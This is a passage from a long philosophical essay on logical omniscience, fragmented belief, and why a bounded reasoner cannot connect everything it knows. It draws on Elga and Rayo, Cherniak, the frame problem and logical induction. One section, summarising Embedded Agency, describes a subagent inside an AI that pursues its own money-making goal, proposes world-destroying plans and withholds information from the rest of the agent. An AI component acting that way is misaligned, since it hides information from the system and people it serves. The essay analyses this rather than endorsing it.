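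A row can contain a coherent probability function and still get logic wrong, because the function covers possible worlds that include some where people use "and" or "not" in unusual ways. A long sentence that is contradictory in our English is true in some of those worlds. The row must rule out unusual uses only for the sentences in view. This again applies Stalnaker's idea about words, without which every row would be logically omniscient.

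An agent is competent on this account if each obvious entailment appears in her table wherever she attends to the sentences involved. She can still fall short of omniscience because no single row contains all of these entailments. Elga and Rayo apply this to Gottlob Frege, who published a logical system that Bertrand Russell, in a letter of 1902, showed to be inconsistent. Frege understood his own axioms and could follow any simple inference from them. But he could draw the inference that mattered only when he was thinking about a particular consequence of one axiom, and he first thought about that consequence when he read Russell's letter.

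Local coherence is a demanding standard for something meant to describe ordinary competence. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with an example about a card from a shuffled deck. If you are thinking about whether the card is an ace and whether it's a heart, your credences should be 4/52 and 13/52, with 1/52 for the ace of hearts. Local coherence then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 that it's an ace or a heart. Many sensible people would need a moment to work that out. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, says everyone he knows would fail the test, and asks whether we need a pass mark at all. Degrees of competence might be more useful.

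### Choosing what to think about

Elga and Rayo also use the table to model a train of thought. Each time the agent attends to some sentences, she gains the obvious logical information about them. Every row of her table then updates on that information, so it is available for whatever she does next.

In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. Writing S for "it's sunny" and W for "it's windy", the sentence is:

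((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

If Watson thinks about "S and not W" together with S, he can see that the first part of the sentence is true exactly when it's sunny. In the same way, he can see that the last part, "(S and W) or W", is true exactly when it's windy. The middle part requires that it not be both. The whole sentence therefore requires it to be sunny and windy but not both, so he should refuse the bet.

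He can't see this at a glance, and local coherence doesn't require him to. Elga and Rayo construct a model in which Watson attends to n sentences, including the long one but not all its parts, and gives the long one a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ. For three sentences, this minimum is 1/8. If he gives it exactly 1/8, the bet is worth £12.50 to him and costs £5, so he expects to gain £7.50. If his only options were to accept or refuse, he should accept.

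His other option is to think it over. If he expects thinking to settle the question, he would buy the bet only if the sentence turned out to be true. By his present credences, this would gain him £95 one time in eight, or £11.88 on average, which is £4.38 more than accepting at once. If he values the time and trouble of thinking at less than £4.38, thinking is the best choice by the ordinary rule of expected utility.

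The same rule applies to what he should think about. Halfway through, he could attend to a part of the sentence that he hasn't looked at yet, go back to one he has just finished with, or enjoy a childhood memory. If his current row makes it likely that only the new part will help, and he wants the money enough, he should attend to the new part. (Deciding what to think about also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to do that. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this regress and leave it for further work.)

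Mara's case is a problem for both parts of this model. Access tables are meant to represent people like her, but if we extend the model from "and" and "or" to arithmetic in the obvious way, its account of thinking makes her lapse impossible. When the examiner asks for 3 × 17, Mara gains the information that 3 × 17 = 51, and every row of her table updates on it, including the row for judging whether 51 is prime. That row also contains the definition of a prime, so she should get the answer right ten questions later.

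Elga and Rayo call their proposal a toy model and say that a more general one probably wouldn't update every row. They also assume perfect memory, for simplicity. Egan objects to updating every row as well, because it is too much to expect of people and because Watson could refuse the bet if only the rows he uses in that decision changed. But if an insight reaches only some rows, we need to know which ones. This is the central question about internal sharing, and the model doesn't help with it because Elga and Rayo assume that an insight reaches every row.

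The rule for choosing what to think about is less strict. Suppose Mara scores a point for a correct answer and her credence that 51 is prime is 0.9. By her own estimate, trying to divide by 3 could raise her expected score by at most 0.1 points. She should probably try it if the quiz is untimed. In a timed quiz, she might be right to answer immediately, in which case her mistake would be rational under this rule.

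Egan thinks this misses one way an agent can go wrong. Suppose he has promised to pick up his children from school but the promise doesn't come to mind, so he stays at his desk and works on his comments. That is the best thing to do given the information he is using, but he should have been using other information. The fragmented choice rule evaluates what an agent does given the row she is in, not whether she should have been in that row. Mara's mistake is more like Egan's than Watson's, because Mara had already worked out the answer and Watson never had.

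### When a row contains too much

Bjerring and Tang accept most of this framework for the sake of argument. They grant that people can have fragmented beliefs and that logical ignorance can be ignorance about words. They argue that these two ideas still don't give us a reasoner who is competent but not omniscient.

Their main result is that, within a single fragment, an agent who knows some premises and the rules of inference also knows everything that the rules yield from those premises. The proof follows the derivation line by line. In every world the fragment leaves open, the premises are true and the first rule used preserves truth, so the first new line is also true. The same reasoning applies to each later line, however long the derivation is.

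Bjerring and Tang use propositional logic, but arithmetic shows the problem just as well. Suppose Mara's row for prime numbers includes the definition of a prime and the general method for multiplying two-digit numbers. In every world that fits these, 83 × 97 is 8,051, so 8,051 isn't prime. The row therefore contains this information too, and Mara ought to see it at once.

We could avoid this by splitting the row until the premises and rules never occur together. Bjerring and Tang reply that such extreme fragmentation would destroy competence. If someone knew that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot there are many fountains there, we couldn't predict that she would conclude anything about fountains. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes a related point by the philosopher Soysal about single tasks. A chess player choosing a move still knows the rules and the position of the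 pieces, which is everything she needs for that task, but she can still miss the mate.

Elga and Rayo's own model suggests a better reply. Their rows contain logical information only about the sentences the agent is attending to, so no row needs to cover every case of a rule. Mara's row could include how multiplication works for 3 and 5 but not for 83 and 97.

Bjerring and Tang answer that first-year logic students learn inference rules in general form and use them to solve problems. The general rule is a contingent fact about words, like the others, so there is no principled reason to exclude it from a row. They add that if a student is attending to A, B and the rule for "and", it seems odd for "A and B" to be in view but not "B and (A and B)", which has no new parts.

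The second point is the weaker one. We can keep adding "and B" to the sentence forever, and nobody can attend to all the results. But this limit on attention doesn't help once the general rule is in the row, because the rule covers every sentence, whether or not anyone attends to it.

Elga and Rayo could explain what it takes to know a general rule in the same way they explain Frege's belief that every concept has an extension (roughly, a set of the things it applies to). It is impossible for every concept to have one, so no row of Frege's table could give the claim a high probability. They say he believed it because his table as a whole predicted the right behaviour, such as asserting the sentence and relying on it in proofs. A logic student might likewise know a rule by applying it reliably in one row after another. Bjerring and Tang consider a suggestion like this and reply that it doesn't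 show that people can't *also* have the rule in a single row.

Strictly, they're right, but Elga and Rayo only need a way to describe the student without making her omniscient, and this seems to be one. The drawback is that we can no longer read a row literally. When somebody asks the student whether the rule always holds, she confidently says yes. The natural entry for that row is the rule itself, but we have to enter something weaker, such as the information that a certain sentence in her textbook is true. So the model survives the objection, but partly because the modeller deliberately leaves out the information that would make her omniscient.

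### Limits on processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* takes Bjerring and Tang's objection as a reason to give up fragments. It proposes instead to explain limited access by how a system processes what it has stored. Its first example is a machine that Stalnaker invented.

A machine takes two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, their states determine whether the sum is even, because it is even exactly when they match. But nothing in the machine compares them, so its behavior can't depend on whether the sum is even. Adding component C, which gives one output when A and B match and another when they differ, lets the machine respond to whether the sum is even. However, it can't respond to whether the first number is even, because C gives the same output for 2 and 4 as for 3 and 5.

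The paper uses the machine to distinguish limited access from fragmentation. A fragment guides behaviour in at least some situations. In the machine with C, component A carries the information that the first number is even, but that information never guides the machine's behaviour. So the machine has limited access to the information but no fragment that contains it.

A second machine tests whether one formula entails another. It applies inference rules to the first formula and reports an entailment if it reaches the second within a time limit. Otherwise it stops without reporting anything. Suppose the first formula entails a second and the second entails a third. The machine may have time to derive the second from the first, and the third from the second, but not the third from the first. Here the time limit explains the pattern that caused trouble for Elga and Rayo.

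The paper also returns to the Princeton example. Lewis's first fragment includes the claims that the street runs east–west and that the railroad is parallel to it. Since the fragment is closed under logic, it also includes the claim that the railroad doesn't run north–south. If fragments guide behaviour, he should act on this claim in some situation, but perhaps he never does. Standing by the tracks and wanting to see the rest of the railroad, he might always head north or south, and he might never agree to the sentence "The railroad doesn't run north–south". He could have had the first two beliefs without drawing the conclusion.

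According to the paper, we don't know whether Lewis was like this, but the argument needs only that someone could be. Two closed fragments are the wrong model for that person. A defender of fragments could put the belief about the street and the belief about the parallel in separate rows, which would prevent the conclusion. But if we split a fragment whenever someone fails to draw a conclusion, the fragments no longer explain the failure.

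The two accounts are closer than they look, however. On the paper's definition, a system has access to some information, in a condition and for the purpose of producing a certain behaviour, when it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on that information. An access table also specifies a condition and a purpose. We could write one for the machine with the clock, with one row for each pair of formulas. Elga and Rayo would not object, because their tables are neutral about mechanism, so that two creatures with completely different brains can have the same information for the same purpose. The paper does reject the requirement that each row be closed under logic. It has the better case here, because processing determines how far a conclusion spreads in real people, and a possible-worlds row cannot represent processing.

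Stalnaker accepted that some failures of access come from limits on computation rather than from fragmented belief. He points out that his first machine also has the information about whether each of its numbers is prime, but it would need more components to use that information.

Neither machine explains Mara's case, though. The one with the clock would have found that 51 isn't prime, because dividing by 3 takes a second or two. The one without component C couldn't use the information until somebody built the missing connection. Mara needed only to hear "three seventeens", so she already had the connection and didn't use it. Explaining this would require a description of how human memory and attention work. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* states that its approach depends on such a description and doesn't try to provide one.

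### Combining three facts but not eight

Schwarz has a different objection to fragments. He calls them a crude simplification because they don't account for people who can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He thinks they at least address the right problem, which is that people have the information they need but don't put it together.

Suppose that Schwarz needs eight facts to see the mate in two that he overlooked, and can combine any three of them. Then for any three facts, some fragment must contain them all. If no fragment contains more than three, he needs 56 fragments, because there are 56 ways to choose three facts from eight. No fragment can contain all eight, because it would be closed under logic and he would see the mate. The theory allows 56 overlapping fragments, but positing them only restates that his limit is three, without explaining why.

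Elga and Rayo's account of thinking handles this better than their static tables do. Watson works through Moriarty's sentence a piece at a time, and each step makes the next one possible. Combining three facts might take two such steps, and combining eight might take seven. If each step takes some effort and the player might lose track, the player will usually manage the short sequence and often give up on the long one. That would explain why ability falls off gradually. But this explanation relies on both the effort of attention and the chance of forgetting, and their model doesn't include forgetting.

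Schwarz suspects that combining is only part of the problem. In his account, an agent has to retrieve information in a particular format from a large store that holds it in many formats. Retrieval can fail because the format is hard to convert or because the relevant part of the store is poorly indexed. The cyclist who steers correctly but explains it wrongly seems to have trouble with the format. So does Benson-Tilsen's student, who can picture a slanting plane but doesn't connect it with a pair of equations. Mara's trouble seems more like poor indexing.

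An access table represents all of these failures in the same way, with information in one row and a gap in another. Elga and Rayo would consider this a strength, since it lets them describe an agent without knowing how she stores information. Schwarz would also like a theory that doesn't depend on such details, but he isn't sure one is possible, since the failures may have too many different causes.

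### Why the rows differ

Elga and Rayo say that an access table doesn't specify what in a mind links certain information to certain conditions. They think a table can still explain behaviour in one sense, by revealing a pattern in it. Whether it does depends on how we choose the rows.

If Mara's access table has one row for all questions about primes, it can't be right, because she uses the factors of 15 and not those of 51. If it has a separate row for every number, it can fit anything she says, but it is only a list of her answers and doesn't predict what she will say when the examiner asks about 57. Elga and Rayo recommend rows that are fine enough to capture most of the agent's behaviour but coarse enough to be reasonably systematic.

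A sensible compromise for Mara might be one row for numbers in the times tables she learned at school and another for numbers outside them. We would then predict that she will also go wrong on 57, and the players of the prime-number game did find 57 about as hard as 51. But we based this division on what we know about how children learn multiplication. We couldn't have found it in the table, and we would drop it if Mara turned out to have memorised the multiples of 19.

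Egan worries that without further constraints a table may only redescribe what the agent is disposed to do. Some way of pairing situations with information will always fit her behaviour, and usually many will. Even more will fit if her values can also differ from row to row, as Elga and Rayo allow. In Egan's example, two different tables predict that someone will choose to eat cake. In one, only taste comes to mind when she is in front of the cake. In the other, she has both taste and health in mind but believes, in that row, that one slice won't hurt.

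We can reduce this freedom by finding out separately what changes access, as the experiments on analogies did. Catrambone and Holyoak's students compared two stories and then tried the radiation problem. One table could show the idea of converging forces as available for the problem straight after the comparison, and another could show it as available half an hour later only to students who get a hint. Both tables would be accurate for most of the students who could solve the problem at all. But nobody could have worked out from the first table that half an hour of unrelated questions would be enough to make a hint necessary.

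## Why a bounded agent cannot connect everything it knows

An access table records which facts an agent can use for which tasks, but it doesn't explain the gaps. Some of the gaps may need no special explanation, because any agent with limited computing power must have them. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Connecting facts takes computation.
2. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of facts.
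3. A bounded agent has only so much computation to spend.

If all three premises are true, an agent that knows enough will leave some connections unmade, though not necessarily useful ones. The first premise holds even for unrelated facts, since the agent has to compare them to find out that they are unrelated. The second follows from counting, and the third is part of what "bounded" means.

### How many connections there are

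In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) estimated that a person's vocabulary, general knowledge, goals, memories, and perceptual and motor skills add up to about three million items. Most are memories of particular events. He assumed that a person learns something new every waking minute for seventy years and forgets nine-tenths of it, which leaves over two million. He admits that the estimate is crude and that it's hard to say where one item ends and the next begins. But he also mentions artificial intelligence researchers who estimated about a million facts for a very intelligent machine, or for internal medicine alone.

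A million facts make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. Someone who considered one pair per second without stopping would need about 16,000 years to get through the pairs. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would finish the pairs in under ten minutes and the triples in about five years, but the sets of four would take 1.3 million years. Learning one more fact adds a million new pairs and 5 × 10¹¹ new triples.

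Comparing beliefs in pairs can miss a contradiction, so an agent would have to check larger sets too. Suppose Mara believes that her quiz is in the library or the gym, that it isn't in the library, and that it isn't in the gym. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't.

She could find the inconsistency with a truth table, which has one line for every way of making the simple sentences true or false. There are two simple sentences here, "the quiz is in the library" and "the quiz is in the gym", so the table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true, so the beliefs are inconsistent. Each additional simple sentence doubles the number of lines, so a table for *n* simple sentences has 2ⁿ lines.

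Cherniak calculated how far an impossibly fast computer would get with this method. It checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, so it gets through roughly 3 × 10²³ lines per second. If it had been running since the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A set of 138 logically independent beliefs needs about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which would take the computer some 37 billion years. (With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years since the big bang, it couldn't have finished even 137.)

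A program doesn't have to check the whole truth table. Mara's belief that the quiz isn't in the library rules out half of the lines, so a sensible program would skip them. It is harder to say whether any method is fast for every set of beliefs. Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* showed that every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly can be reduced to testing whether a formula is true on every line of its truth table. A set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when the formula "these aren't all true" is true on every line, so a method that always tested consistency quickly would solve all of those problems quickly too. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the question among the field's open problems.

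Cherniak points out that, by Church's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises when the reasoning uses "all" and "some" in full generality. A logically omniscient agent would therefore have to do something that no computer program can do, even with unlimited time.

*Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994), a long paper on Cherniak's arguments, distinguishes idealisations that only simplify quantities, and that a theorist can reverse, from irreversible ones that lose something essential. Omniscience is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface, but for the puzzle about Mara it seems to be an irreversible one. If computation uses no resources, an agent has no reason to organise what it knows or to choose what to recall. If each step uses even a little, the agent is slower and also has to decide which steps to take, and the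 original model doesn't explain how it would decide.

These numbers don't show that any *useful* connection goes unmade. Nearly all of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs are worthless, such as the spelling of "dreamt" paired with the number of Jack's neighbour's apartment. If an agent could identify the few useful pairs with little computation, it might connect all of them and lose nothing by ignoring the rest. The argument therefore needs the further premise that no method using little computation finds every useful connection, and counting pairs can't establish that premise.

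### Choosing what to recall before knowing what matters

A man called Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds a lit match near the opening to look inside. He knows that a flame ignites petrol, since he lights bonfires with matches. He knows that the match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch the tip. He doesn't want to die. Cherniak (1983) tells this story in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* and notes that newspapers often report similar accidents.

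Cherniak explains it with a model of memory that was standard in psychology at the time. In this model, a person has a practically unlimited long-term store and a working memory that holds about six items. All reasoning takes place in working memory, so a belief in the long-term store has almost no effect until the person recalls it. Smith needed light, so he searched what he knew about sources of light and recalled that a match gives light. His belief that flames ignite petrol was stored with what he knew about starting fires, which he didn't search, so he never had both beliefs in mind at once.

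Cherniak argues that Smith still believed, at the fatal moment, that the match could ignite something. Otherwise, we would have to say that people lack a belief whenever they fail to act on it. A person who used a belief on Monday, overlooked it on Tuesday and used it again on Wednesday would have changed his mind twice. It is simpler to suppose that he believed it all along and didn't recall it on Tuesday.

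The details about filing are less convincing. They explain why thinking about light didn't remind Smith of the danger, but he was also thinking about a petrol tank, and one would expect that to remind him that petrol burns. Cherniak has to assume that Smith searched under only one heading, and the only evidence for this is that he lit the match. The word-list experiments show that people can miss a whole category of memories when nothing prompts them to look there, so the general mechanism is real even if this application is a guess.

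A million facts can form about 1.4 × 10³³ different sets of six, and Smith can have only one of those sets in mind at a time. Cherniak argues that if a creature recalled items at random, its actions would have so little to do with its supposed beliefs that we couldn't say it had beliefs. It has to choose better than chance without first examining everything it is choosing from, because that is more work than it can do. The philosopher David Hume marvelled that ideas present themselves "at the very instant, in which they become necessary or useful". He had no explanation for this ability, and called it "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

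Even a computer that can run through a million stored facts in a moment can miss relevant ones if it tests each fact separately, because a fact may be relevant only in combination with others. The fact that flames ignite petrol matters to Smith because his light is a flame, and it wouldn't matter if he were holding an electric torch. Testing facts together could catch such combinations, but the computer would again have too many pairs and triples to check.

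Cherniak's answer to Hume is that a mind can organise its store by subject and search only a small part of it. Suppose an agent divides a million facts into files of equal size and looks for connections only within each file:

| How the agent files a million facts | Pairs within files | Triples within files |
|---|---:|---:|
| One file | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 files of 10,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
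| 1,000 files of 1,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 100,000 files of 10 | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

Dividing its facts into a thousand files leaves the agent with a thousandth of the pairs to check and a millionth of the triples. If nine-tenths of the useful pairs lay within files, it would find them with a thousandth of the work. Smaller files save more work but separate more facts that belong together. Cherniak adds that even files of a sensible size can be badly divided, with related facts scattered among them. Which facts are related depends partly on the questions an agent tends to ask, so the best way to file them varies between agents.

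People file new facts according to the uses they already know about, with some help from evolution and culture, so they are most likely to miss connections that nobody has needed before. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria. They also knew that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. It didn't occur to them that the mould might be releasing something that stopped the bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they may have missed the connection because they had filed the first fact with practical advice about contaminated cultures and the second with microbiological theory. We can't check this now, and the connection looks more obvious to us than it did to them because we know about antibiotics.

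### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers ran into a related difficulty when they tried to write down the effects of actions. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the *frame problem* in 1969. Suppose a robot has a rule that painting a box red makes it red. The robot can't deduce from this rule that the box is still in the same place afterwards. The programmer has to add a rule that painting doesn't change location, another that it doesn't change weight, and so on. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this could take nearly 100,000 rules, almost all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

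Logicians later found compact ways to state that whatever an action isn't known to change stays the same. Meanwhile, philosophers had begun to use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. After an action or a piece of news, an agent has to reconsider some of its beliefs and leave the rest alone. The problem is how it can ignore the irrelevant beliefs without first checking each one for relevance.

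In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, Jerry Fodor gave the best-known reason for thinking it is hard to connect everything one knows. He argued that when people work out what to believe, any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Suppose Mara wants to know whether her bus will be on time. She might need to consider the traffic, but also a football match, a burst water main or the fact that the clocks went back last night, and nobody could list every relevant fact in advance. Fodor added that how well a belief is supported can depend on all of a person's beliefs together, for instance on whether accepting it would make them simpler overall, so an agent can't judge that support by checking only a few of its beliefs.

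If Fodor is right, no way of dividing up beliefs is safe, and the missing premise is hard to reject. Any file that an agent leaves unopened could be needed to answer some question. But his claim is about what *may* be relevant, and an agent can still do well by looking first where relevant facts are most likely to be. If Mara is late, for example, the agent can consider traffic first, because that was probably why she was late last time. The frame problem looks insoluble if we assume that people always find whatever is relevant to a question, and Smith and the microbiologists suggest that they don't.

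Deciding where to look takes thought too, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. Elga and Rayo met the same regress in their account of Watson's thinking. Cherniak thinks that in people it ends with inquiries that natural selection has made automatic, such as turning towards a loud noise. Kant remarked that it is absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful before beginning it, because we can't form any idea of its usefulness beforehand. Cherniak agrees that proof is too much to ask, but points out that people constantly judge whether a subject is relevant to what they're doing. They are often wrong, but they do much better than chance.

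### An index for every question

Even when an agent knows which fact it wants, the way it has stored the fact can make it hard to find. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These had the same listings as an ordinary phone book but were sorted by number instead of name. A hacker who wanted to trick whoever answered a certain number could look up the person's name before calling and use it to win their trust.

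In a book that lists a million names alphabetically with their numbers, you can find any name in about twenty steps by opening the book in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating this with what's left. To find a number in the same book, you'd have to read half a million listings on average. If the book were sorted by number instead, numbers would be the quick ones to find and names would take the long search. Jack's memory of his neighbour is like a book sorted one way, and answering the question about apartment 23-H requires a book sorted the other way.

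Elga and Rayo remark that database designers consider this normal, since arranging information for one purpose often makes it less accessible for others. A phone company could avoid the problem by printing both books, but it would use more paper and have to enter every change twice. If someone forgot one of the entries, the two books would disagree, and the company would give different answers to different callers.

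A designer can maintain two books, but not an index for every possible question. If each listing had ten properties, such as street, occupation and year of birth, people might want to search by any of 1,023 combinations of them. Most of these indexes would be used too rarely to justify the work of keeping them up to date. The designer therefore has to guess which questions will come up, just as Cherniak's agent does when it files a fact.

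Mara's memory seems to have no index that leads from 51 back to its factors, like a cache that stores 51 only under "3 × 17". She does have one for 15, which she would have come across in both directions because it is in the multiplication tables everyone learns. Teachers drill children on multiplication and seldom ask for factors, so this is roughly what we'd expect if people build indexes for the questions they meet. The explanation is plausible and, unlike the counting argument, is about her lapse in particular, but nobody has tested it on the players who got 51 wrong.

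### Agents smaller than their worlds

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent's limits in terms of its place in the physical world. It contrasts two characters, the first of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he is logically omniscient about games, meaning that he always knows how a given game would respond to given button presses.

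Alexei stands for the agents in standard theories of rational choice, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run AIXI.

The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. This undermines the usual account of learning, in which an agent starts with a collection of complete possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with its observations, because Emmy doesn't have room for even one such world. Demski and Garrabrant list several open problems that follow, including how to combine logic with probability for an agent that hasn't worked out all the logical facts.

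Emmy can't hold every consequence of what she knows, however small her world is. Her belief that it's raining already has infinitely many consequences, such as that it's raining or snowing, and that it's raining or snowing or hailing, and no finite mind could store them all. Even if her world were regular enough for a complete description of it to fit in her notebook, she would still need time to compute what the description implied about tomorrow, just as someone who knows the definition of the Fibonacci numbers still has to compute fib(30).

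Emmy also consists of parts, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that these "can work at cross purposes". Suppose an agent wants to save the world and needs money to do it, so it sets up a second agent inside itself whose only aim is to make money. The second agent might suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world. An agent can also create such a part by accident, when it searches a large range of possible solutions and finds one that itself pursues a goal.

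In the example, one part of the agent has information about a plan and doesn't share it with another part that badly needs it. A better index wouldn't fix this, because the money-making part does better by its own standard if the rest doesn't find out, and the rest would need some way to check what it is told. No part of Mara, by contrast, seems to gain from withholding what her knowledge of multiplication implies about 51.

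Demski and Garrabrant describe their paper as an informal survey of obstacles, and they propose no mechanism for getting a fact from one part of an agent to another. They do show how much the standard theory of rational agents takes for granted, and they add conflict between parts to the reasons sharing might fail.

### When keeping facts apart helps

If an agent can't make every connection, a missed one isn't always a sign that something is wrong with the agent. Mara's answer about 51 is a mistake when judged on its own, but we can also judge the habits that led to it. A habit of testing every number for divisibility by 3 would have prevented the mistake in the quiz, but she would also have to test the numbers on buses and price tags. Cherniak writes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality." He claims only that a mind as large and slow as ours needs some division of this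 kind, not that people have the best possible arrangement.

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, made a similar defence in response to *Occam's Guillotine*, which Namespace co-wrote. The commenter argued that brains have limits, so it can make sense to keep useful heuristics that one knows are inconsistent. Tensile strength, for example, is a crude idea compared with the wave function of the universe, but engineers can build bridges with it. This is a good reason to have more than one model of the same thing. It doesn't quite defend Mara, because an engineer knows that the models differ and roughly where each one stops working, whereas she didn't know that two of her answers conflicted.

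Compartments can also keep errors from spreading. In the Fibonacci table, one wrong entry corrupted every later one, because the program used each result to calculate the next. Cherniak argues that a mistake in one belief can likewise spread to the rest if a mind's beliefs are densely connected. He describes the compartments in human belief as "valuable quarantines on bug propagation". Lewis's fragments kept his contradiction about Princeton from spreading in the same way.

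But Cherniak also notes that dense connections between beliefs help expose errors. A mistaken belief connected to many others is likely to contradict one of them, while an isolated one can go unnoticed for years. Separating beliefs therefore limits the damage from an error but makes the error harder to find.

An agent can get some of both benefits by keeping its calculations separate and comparing the results. The function that counts ways to climb stairs had its own table, so it recalculated the Fibonacci numbers. This repeated work is useful if the first table contains the faulty 11, because the staircase function will still give the right count for 30 stairs, and anyone who compares it with the faulty fib(30) will see that something is wrong. If the two functions had shared a table, they would have agreed on the wrong answer. For the same reason, two accountants who check the same books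 should not look at each other's sums until both have finished.

An agent can even do worse by reasoning further. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either $5 or $10, is designed to get as much money as it can, and has access to its own code. It first searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

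The reason involves this sentence, P: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." Suppose the program finds a proof of P. Then it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is also true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a program that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the program finds a proof of P and takes the smaller sum.

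A version of the program that stopped searching for proofs sooner would have taken the $10. Getting more logical facts to the part of an agent that makes decisions can therefore lead to worse decisions if that part handles them badly. This isn't a general argument for ignorance, because the fault is in how the program uses proofs to compare its options.

The usual reply to these defences is that compartments save effort but also allow contradictions to persist. The psychologist W. J. McGuire saw persistent inconsistency in people's opinions as a sign of "logic-tight" compartments, and cited studies suggesting that people with authoritarian personalities use them to defend their self-image. He thought that just asking people to state related beliefs close together would lead them to make those beliefs more consistent, and called this the Socratic effect. Cherniak argues that any creature with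 a memory like ours must show a similar effect. Beliefs in long-term storage can't be used to correct one another, so contradictions accumulate there. The creature would never notice them unless it were better at noticing contradictions among the few beliefs it had in mind.

Complete consistency isn't a sensible aim for a bounded agent. Suppose Mara has a million beliefs and each is 99.9% likely to be true. She should expect about a thousand of them to be false, so it seems reasonable for her to believe that at least one is. But if she adds this belief, her beliefs can't all be true together. The philosopher Keith Lehrer concluded that people should not accept it. Cherniak thinks they should, because a set of beliefs that large is almost certainly inconsistent already and the new one is very likely to be true. He points out that this depends on the size of the set, since it would be absurd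 for someone with only two beliefs to assert both and add that one was false.

The effort of searching many beliefs excuses an agent for not having looked for a contradiction, and so it excuses Lewis's years of being wrong about the railroad in Princeton. It doesn't excuse keeping the contradiction after someone has pointed it out, because the agent then has only to compare two or three beliefs that it already has in mind. Lewis revised his map when he saw the conflict, and Mara withdrew her answer when she heard "three seventeens". If she had gone on insisting that 51 was prime, neither the number of her beliefs nor the effort of searching them would explain it.

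## Logical induction, in which facts spread through prices

An agent will have to act on some logical questions before it has worked out the answers, however well it organises what it knows. Its uncertainty about them is called *logical uncertainty*, and it remains even after the agent has made every observation it could. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. You know exactly which program it runs, but not what it will output. Your uncertainty is logical if the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, but not if it depends on an input set by a coin toss that you didn't see.

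Ordinary probability theory handles the coin but not the digit, because a coherent agent is already certain of every logical truth. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, on which a person's credences have to respect an entailment only once the person has established it. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) approaches the problem through an example from the history of science. In 1915, Einstein found that his theory of gravity accounted for an unexpected drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. He became more confident in the theory because he had learned that it entailed the drift, which a coherent agent would have known from the start. Garber's remedy is to treat "A entails B" as a plain sentence with no inner structure, like "it's raining", within a single inquiry. A coherent agent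 can then give it almost any credence. To make it behave like an entailment, he requires the agent's credence in "A, and A entails B" to equal her credence in "A, and A entails B, and B".

Suppose Mara's credence is 0.9 that 3 × 17 is 51 and 0.1 that 51 is not prime. Garber's condition allows this, provided that her credence that the first claim entails the second is at most 0.2. He can therefore describe her as coherent only if she doubts the step from a product to "not prime", but she took that step with 15 without hesitating. His condition also doesn't specify what credence she should give an entailment that nobody has proved yet. Garrabrant and colleagues set out to answer that question. They worked at MIRI, and the second author, Benson-Tilsen, later recalled the talk there about internal sharing.

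### A market in sentences

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence of a formal language and a column for every day. Each day she writes down her current credences. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with a long enough row of ones they would have to count.

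Each day, a *deductive process* gives her a finite list of theorems that includes everything from the day before. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The process is reliable but slow, and the reasoner should do better than wait for it.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge whether her credences are reasonable by treating them as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false. If her credence in the sentence is 0.75, anyone can buy a share from her or sell her one for 75 cents.

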